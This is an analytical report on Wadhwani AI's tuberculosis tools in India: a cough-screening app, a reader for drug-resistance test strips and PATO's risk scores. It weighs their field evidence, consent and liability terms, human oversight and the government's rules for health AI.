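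Huddart and colleagues warn that models trained on people with symptoms may do worse in the general population, where many people with TB have no symptoms. This applies to Cough Against TB, because its training data came from health facilities but health workers also use it for screening in villages.

The best field evidence comes from Swaasa, a rival Indian app. An early study by Yellapu, Rudraraju and colleagues (2023), *Development and clinical validation of Swaasa AI platform for screening and prioritization*, reported 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, according to Huddart and colleagues. *Prospective field deployment of Swaasa® AI for community-based screening of tuberculosis* (Nammi, Sripada and colleagues, 2026) reports that later tests at several sites gave 80% and 65%, both below the WHO targets. It also describes a six-week trial in Andhra Pradesh, in which health workers screened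 7,879 people and sent 780 for molecular tests, which look for the bacterium's DNA. Eleven of the 780 had TB (1.4%), compared with 1.3% in earlier screening there by other methods.

Of the 780 people, 23 had symptoms, and seven of those had TB. Four of the other 757 also had TB. Symptom questions would have missed these four, but finding them took 757 tests, or about 189 per case. The trial did not systematically test people whom the app had cleared, so nobody knows how many cases the app missed. Staff of Salcit, the company that makes Swaasa, co-wrote the paper.

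Between July 2025 and March 2026, a Delhi programme took chest X-rays of 168,568 residents of slum areas, whether or not they had symptoms, and used AI software from Qure.ai to flag suspicious images. The researchers followed people until they had a laboratory result, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026).

| | Cough Against TB, to July 2025 | Swaasa, Andhra Pradesh, 2026 | AI-read X-rays, Delhi, 2025–26 |
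|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 122,000 | 7,879 | 168,568 |
| Flagged | 20,815 (17%) | 780 (10%) | 18,377 (11%) |
| Had a laboratory test | Not published | 780 | 16,866 |
| Confirmed TB | Not published | 11 | 877 |
| Confirmed per 100 tested | Unknown | 1.4 | 5.2 |

The Delhi programme found nearly four times as many cases per test as Swaasa did. Location may explain part of the gap, since TB spreads easily in crowded slums. The X-ray study also did not test the people it had cleared, so the sensitivity of its screening is unknown. Still, it reports figures for every step from screening to confirmed disease, while Cough Against TB has published them for only the first two. The institute and the Central TB Division could presumably supply the missing figures from the laboratory results in Ni-kshay.

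X-rays need machines, power and trained staff, so a phone app could still be useful in places X-ray machines can't reach. But the case for an app is getting weaker because the 2026 campaign is adding more than 2,000 hand-held X-ray devices with built-in AI.

### Reading drug-resistance tests

After diagnosing a patient, the clinic needs to know which drugs will work. A line probe assay is a laboratory test for resistance genes in the patient's TB bacteria. DNA from the sample binds to a paper strip and leaves up to 27 dark bands, whose pattern shows whether the strain resists particular drugs. According to *Automatic Interpretation of Line Probe Assay Test for Tuberculosis* (Agrawal, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a technician can take up to an hour to read a sheet of 24 strips. The paper describes Wadhwani AI's automated reader.

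The software straightens a scan of the sheet and cuts out each strip. One model finds the dark bands, and another identifies which of the 27 bands each one is by comparing its position with a reference strip. Fixed rules then turn the pattern into "resistant", "sensitive" or "invalid" for each drug.

Faint bands are hard to read, and even experts disagree about them. The team therefore trained a second interpreter, a neural network that also uses the darkness of each band. A strip goes to a technician if the network and the fixed rules give different results, or if a third model predicts that the network is wrong.

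The strip reader is the only one of the four tools with a published validation from the ICMR, whose TB research institute tested it on 3,051 strips from ten laboratories in 2023 and 2024. Accuracy was 92–100%, depending on the resistance gene, according to Verma (2026), *AI Tool Shows High Accuracy in TB Drug-Resistance Screening, ICMR-NIRT Study Finds*. The reader was clearly weaker on some targets, with sensitivity as low as 80%. About a third of samples went to a human, and experts changed the reading in 3–9% of all cases. Verma calls the validation independent, but its third author, P. Balraj, appears to be Prasaanth Balraj of Wadhwani AI, who also worked on the 2024 paper.

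The validation shows that the software reads strips about as well as experts do, but whether patients get the right drugs sooner also depends on how many laboratories use it. In January 2026 Wadhwani AI said the reader was deployed in more than 97 laboratories and "set to" affect 400,000 tests a year, roughly the national total when the 2024 paper came out. In September its website still called the reader "ready for widescale lab deployment". Wadhwani AI has not published how many strips the software has read in routine use.

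### PATO and the patients most at risk

PATO (Prediction of Adverse TB Outcomes) estimates which patients are likely to die or abandon treatment. It uses information that staff already enter in Ni-kshay when treatment starts, so patients don't have to provide anything more. The model gives each patient a risk score and flags the 35% with the highest scores. Chaudhary reports in *Antimicrobial Resistance in TB*, on the institute's site, that this group includes 69% of the patients who go on to have a bad outcome.

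The institute cites national rates of 4.2% for deaths and 2.6% for patients lost to follow-up. At those rates, 68 of every 1,000 patients would die or be lost to follow-up. PATO would flag 350 of the 1,000, including 47 of the 68. A flagged patient would have about a 13% chance of one of these outcomes, compared with 3% for the rest. This is useful for deciding whom to visit first, but PATO would miss the other 21 patients, nearly a third of the 68.

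TB health visitors receive a list of the flagged patients in their area through Ni-kshay or a follow-up app called eCLAMP. They then phone or visit the patients, check that they have their medicine and advise their families. High-risk patients also receive a monthly food kit. Monika Kaura, a district TB officer in Haryana, told Wadhwani AI that not every health worker has a phone or laptop to view the list. One visitor in Chandigarh kept her own copy in a notebook.

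In March 2025 the ministry said that adverse outcomes had fallen by 27% after PATO's deployment. It gave no starting rate, period or comparison group, and no study behind the claim seems to be public. The wording suggests a simple before-and-after comparison, which would not separate PATO's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period.

TB care in India was improving anyway. TB deaths there fell by about 28% between 2015 and 2024, according to *Predictors of treatment outcomes in adults with drug–sensitive Tuberculosis in Maharashtra, India* (2026), which cites the WHO's global report. At that pace, the national trend alone would probably not produce a 27% drop in two years. But nobody can subtract the trend from the ministry's figure without knowing what period the figure covers.

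PATO is supposed to work by getting patients extra attention, so an effect from extra visits would count in its favour. It is harder to establish whether the model chooses patients for those visits better than a simple checklist would. The programme already aims to assess every patient for intensive care based on disease severity, nutrition, general condition and other illnesses. A randomised trial could give some districts PATO's list and others only the checklist, with the same number of visits in both.

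The institute's own figures also give reason to doubt that patients got much extra attention. By May 2024 the system had enrolled 105,258 patients in ten states, and health workers had logged a little over 16,000 calls and visits. Even if only 35% of patients were flagged, that is less than one contact for every two flagged patients. Workers surely made some visits they did not log, but a few phone calls seem unlikely to have prevented more than a quarter of deaths and dropouts.

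Isolating PATO's effect is now even harder. The current campaign uses PATO's list, but since late 2024 the government has also doubled the monthly nutrition payment to 1,000 rupees and recruited more than 200,000 young volunteers to support patients.

### Funding after USAID

USAID supported both PATO and Cough Against TB, the latter through a project called TRACE-TB. USAID's TB grant to the institute should have ended around mid-2024, before the American government dismantled the agency in 2025. If that schedule held, the closure ruled out a renewal but did not interrupt the grant. The institute does not appear to have said how the closure affected its budget or staff.

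The tools have remained in use since the agency closed. The ministry reported more cough screenings in late 2025, and the 2026 campaign relies on the map and PATO. In Kurukshetra, a district of Haryana, the institute now works with the corporate charity programme of Genpact, an outsourcing company, according to The CSR Universe's *Kurukshetra Showcases AI-Driven Innovations to Strengthen TB Control on World TB Day* (2026). It is unclear who pays for the tools elsewhere.

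## What the institute says about responsible AI and low-resource settings

Wadhwani AI does not seem to have published a general policy on responsible AI. Its leaders have given their views in interviews and at conferences, and the terms of use for its apps show how the institute applies some of those views. The leaders prefer simple, well-tested models to the most advanced ones, and they want to involve government from the start.

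### Traditional AI, small AI and frontier AI

On 5 October 2026 Shekar Sivasubramanian told Business Standard that traditional AI can solve more than 70–80% of India's social-sector problems, without frontier language or reasoning models (the most capable general-purpose systems). By traditional AI he presumably means models trained for one task, such as the moth detector in CottonAce. He gave no basis for the percentage, which is probably a practitioner's impression drawn largely from problems that officials already thought AI could help with.

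He said the institute uses frontier AI only as an assistant, to help staff analyse data and build a rough version of a project, which they then refine. This describes the institute's internal work better than its full range of products, since the HealthVaani chatbot almost certainly uses a language model, though not necessarily a frontier one.

Sivasubramanian also said that "the technology forms a small part of the solution" and that people and their circumstances matter more. The experience of some CottonAce users supports this, as they received a correct warning but could not find the pesticide. He also emphasised reuse, which he said "converts AI from experimentation to engineering". This is more convincing for software than for trained models. The first CottonAce model, for example, missed far more infestations when Dalmia and colleagues tested it on the next season's photos from the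 same district.

He had argued for caution in an April 2025 interview with Chintapali (2025), *Pioneering AI For Social Good*. He said that city users understand that AI sometimes makes mistakes, but that trust and reliability matter most for rural users. He wanted India to focus on well-tested, explainable tools that work in many languages and by voice, instead of pursuing the most advanced technology.

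Chief scientist Alpan Raval chaired a session on "small AI" on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting in New Delhi. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *How Small AI Solutions Are Creating Big Social Change* (2026), he first defined small AI as models that need little data, cost little to run, work on local devices and are meaningful to the communities they serve. He then widened the term to any AI that respects people's local context, even if the model is very large.

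The institute's other summit session, on 17 February, was about putting responsible AI into practice, according to Wadhwani AI (2026). The institute did not bill either session as a discussion of the dangers of frontier AI, such as loss of human control or help with building weapons. Neither the institute, which mostly builds narrow tools, nor its leaders appear to have taken a public position on those dangers or on whether governments should restrict the most powerful models.

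### Keeping a human in command

Wadhwani AI says Raval always works with a "human-in-command" philosophy, but does not define the phrase. Under European Commission guidelines on AI ethics, a human "in the loop" can intervene in each decision, while a human "in command" oversees the system as a whole and decides when, and whether, to use it. In that sense, the health ministry is in command of the institute's health tools. The health officer or doctor who is with the patient is responsible for checking individual results.

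A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment* sets four conditions for such checking to protect patients: the person must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. A doctor on eSanjeevani has the authority to ignore a suggested diagnosis but may not have time to assess it, because consultations are so short. The cough app gives a health worker very little to assess.

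Sunil Wadhwani said at the summit that the app gives the probability that a person has TB, not just a yes or no. But Wadhwani AI's terms for the health workers' version describe only two results, "likely" and "not likely" to have pulmonary TB. If workers see only those results, they can't use the app to tell a borderline case from a clear one.

An article in *The Lancet*, excerpted by Pakenham-Walsh, cites studies in which clinicians often deferred to an algorithm even when other information contradicted it. It calls constant human oversight "structurally unrealistic" in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads. The article favours moving legal responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, while the institute's terms take the opposite approach.

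### Consent, data and liability

The institute has three apps that record coughs, and their terms differ. Before using Cough Against TB, a health worker must explain the procedure in the patient's language and obtain informed consent. A parent or guardian must consent for anyone aged 7 to 18, and the app is not for younger children. The terms do not require a signature.

Swasthya Nagaram, an app that manages TB screening in cities from the first household visit to X-rays and laboratory tests, requires a signature in the app from each person screened. Under Wadhwani AI's terms for the app, the data, including cough recordings and diagnoses, belong to the app's owners and "the relevant public health authority". Wadhwani AI co-owns the app with the International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease, not the Central TB Division.

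The Cough Against TB terms are mainly a contract with the health worker. The worker lets the owners use "your data" for research and to improve the app, and can ask them to correct personal details. There seems to be no separate procedure for patients to withdraw a recording, and no deadline for the owners to delete it. Under the privacy policy, however, the owners encrypt the data, do not sell or rent personal information, and promise to dispose of it once it has served its purpose.

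They may also disclose personal information to the police and other officials. Wadhwani AI's privacy policy promises to tell people by email about any disclosure, but the terms of use, which a health worker also has to accept, allow the owners to give no notice before or after.

Most of the legal risk falls on the worker, who agrees to cover the owners' costs if a claim arises from the worker's "use or misuse" of the app. The owners limit their own liability to what the worker paid for the service, which is free. The Swasthya Nagaram terms also rule out liability for delayed diagnosis and "misclassification by AI tools". Software companies often use such clauses, and a court might not apply them to an injured patient who never agreed to them. Still, they fit badly with the view of a panel on AI in education that included Sunil Wadhwani. According to a summary in *Safe AI in Education*, from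 Goa's Directorate of Higher Education, the panel concluded that developers and deployers share responsibility for harm.

### Warnings about accuracy and bias

The institute has published accuracy figures for Cough Against TB in a disclaimer within the terms of use. Using symptoms and cough sounds together, the model reached 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity on test data. The sensitivity meets the WHO's target for community screening, but the specificity falls short of the required 70%. The disclaimer does not include the number of people in the test or the number who had TB.

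These figures also do not match the app's results in the field. A test with 60% specificity flags 40% of people who do not have TB, but the app flagged only 17% of health workers' screenings up to July 2025. The institute may have set a stricter cut-off, which would make the app miss more cases. Or people in villages may have fewer symptoms than the clinic patients whose data trained the model, which may also make TB harder to detect in those who have it. Either way, the 90% figure may not hold in villages.

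The terms of the third app, Wadhwani AI's *Cough for TB*, contain franker warnings. They restrict this version, which people use to check themselves, to "selected geographies and demographics" that suit the model's training data. But they do not name the places or groups, and elsewhere they offer the app to the general population of India aged 18 to 100. Users therefore cannot tell whether the model suits them.

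The same terms acknowledge that the model may have undiscovered biases and require users to report any they find by email. The institute is right to admit this, but individual users are badly placed to help, because someone who gets a wrong result sees only one error. To find a bias, an analyst would have to compare results across many people by sex, age, region or language, and check them against laboratory tests. Only the institute and its government partners are likely to have the data for that.

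The institute expects to monitor its models. Its job description for machine-learning engineers includes "continuous model monitoring" after deployment, but the institute has not published results from such monitoring for the cough apps.

### Government rules and missing audits

In December 2025 a member of parliament asked what rules ensure that health AI tools manage data safely. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare listed five:

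- the electronics and IT ministry's AI governance guidelines
- the ICMR's ethical guidelines for AI in biomedical research and health care
- the Information Technology Act 2000
- the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 and its rules
- the health ministry's own information security policy.

The ministry said that strict adherence to these and other applicable standards "ensures high operational reliability", but compliance does not guarantee reliability. A data protection law can govern who may keep a recording of a cough, for example, but a tool can comply with it fully and still miss half the cases. The ministry gave no error rates in its answer and mentioned no audits. There seems to be no public audit of the institute's tools against the five sets of rules. The closest is the ICMR's validation of the strip reader, which tested accuracy rather than compliance.

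Speakers at an undated panel held with Wadhwani AI called for stress tests, supervised trials with users, randomised controlled trials and continuous monitoring, according to Nasscom's *Panel on AI for Social Good*. Makarand Tapaswi, one of the institute's scientists, was on the panel. The institute does not appear to have published a randomised trial of any of the tools described here.

### The case for deploying early

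Sunil Wadhwani made the fullest case for working through government in a talk at the summit on 20 February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships* (2026). In its first years, he said, the institute built technology it was proud of, "and nothing happened". It now plans how a tool will reach large numbers of people before building it. The institute is responsible for the technology, and the government for much of the deployment. He said that fitting tools into existing government platforms, such as Ni-kshay, was probably the institute's key finding.

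The argument for this approach is strong, because the alternative to an imperfect tool is often very poor care or none. The Gates Foundation, which funds the institute, points out in *Building Intelligence into India’s Healthcare Story* that the nearest specialist can be hundreds of kilometres away. At Raval's session, the foundation's Zameer Brey cited a World Bank study of eight countries in which health workers diagnosed five simple conditions correctly only half the time. A tool could make many mistakes and still improve on that. Some faults show up only in ordinary use, and waiting also does harm, because people with undetected TB go on infecting others.

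Wadhwani's own evidence for success was much weaker. He said Cough Against TB had raised the rate of TB detection by 25% in the past year. If he meant the national rate, that is impossible. The app usually flags 17% of the people it screens, so it would have flagged about 28,000 of the 162,000 people screened by the end of November 2025. Even if all of them had TB, they would make up only about 1% of the 2.7 million new cases the national programme found in a year. If he meant only the places that use the app, his figure is well above the 12–16% that the ministry reports.

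### Objections and replies

The main objection is that tools are spreading before anyone has finished testing them. The ICMR was reportedly still validating Cough Against TB more than two years after health workers began using it. Brey, who favours AI in health care, argued at the summit for models with "zero error" whose reasoning people can audit. He asked who would board a plane with a 95% chance of landing safely. Antoine Tesniere, a French professor of medicine, replied that doctors don't meet such standards either, and that the fair comparison is with existing care. He thinks a doctor and an algorithm together do best.

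Tesniere has the better standard, but applying it requires comparing the tool with existing care on the same kind of patients, and no such comparison is public for the cough app. Raval also asked whether models fail less predictably than people, even when they are more accurate on average, and Tesniere agreed that they do. Health workers learn which cases they tend to get wrong, but this is harder to learn about a model whose errors seem random.

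Early deployment is much easier to defend where the app only adds people to the list for testing than where workers also use it to decide whom not to test, a practice one health officer in Mizoram described. The government could also learn more from early deployment at little cost. Programmes usually expand a few districts at a time, so officials could choose the order at random and compare districts that have a tool with those still waiting for it.

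Illango Patchamuthu of the World Bank warned at the same session that once a tool fails, the community will not believe in it. By that reasoning, a bad early version could make people distrust a better one later.

New tools can also mean more work for people who have little time. CNA's *From coughs to X-rays* (2026) describes fitting AI into the routines of "already stretched workers" as a condition for expanding it in rural India. Wadhwani agrees, saying that officials can push a tool from the top but workers will use it only if it makes their own lives easier. By his test, the cough app is failing in Haryana, where many of the registered workers barely use it. CDSS has been used far more, probably because it is part of a form that health officers had to fill in anyway.

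Consent is also harder to give freely when the state provides the care, though this is an inference that the institute's critics do not appear to have made. A villager may depend on the same health worker for medicine, referrals and nutrition payments, and may not feel able to refuse. The cough app's terms forbid screening without consent, but they include no instruction to use the usual symptom questions when someone refuses. The defence is that a cough recording carries little physical risk and that finding TB protects other people. That justifies asking for the recording, but not keeping it to train future models. The institute could ask for separate consent to do that.

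The government also seems to be coming to rely on one donor-funded supplier for many different jobs. According to Wadhwani, the institute builds and deploys AI tools, trains senior civil servants in the uses of AI, and helps ministries write data governance standards. The circle of experts is small too. The institute held its responsible AI session with a centre at IIT Madras, an engineering university. The centre's head, Balaraman Ravindran, led the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines and is the founding head of the university's Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. There is no sign that these ties have influenced any decision, but they make outside evaluation more valuable.

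In the institute's defence, its tools cost the government little, and ministries also work with other suppliers, such as Qure.ai for chest X-rays. The government runs the main platforms and could keep them going without the institute. But it would still need people who know how to retrain the models, and the institute has most of that knowledge. A ministry could change supplier more easily if its contract gave it the code, the training data and the test results. It is unclear whether the existing agreements provide these.
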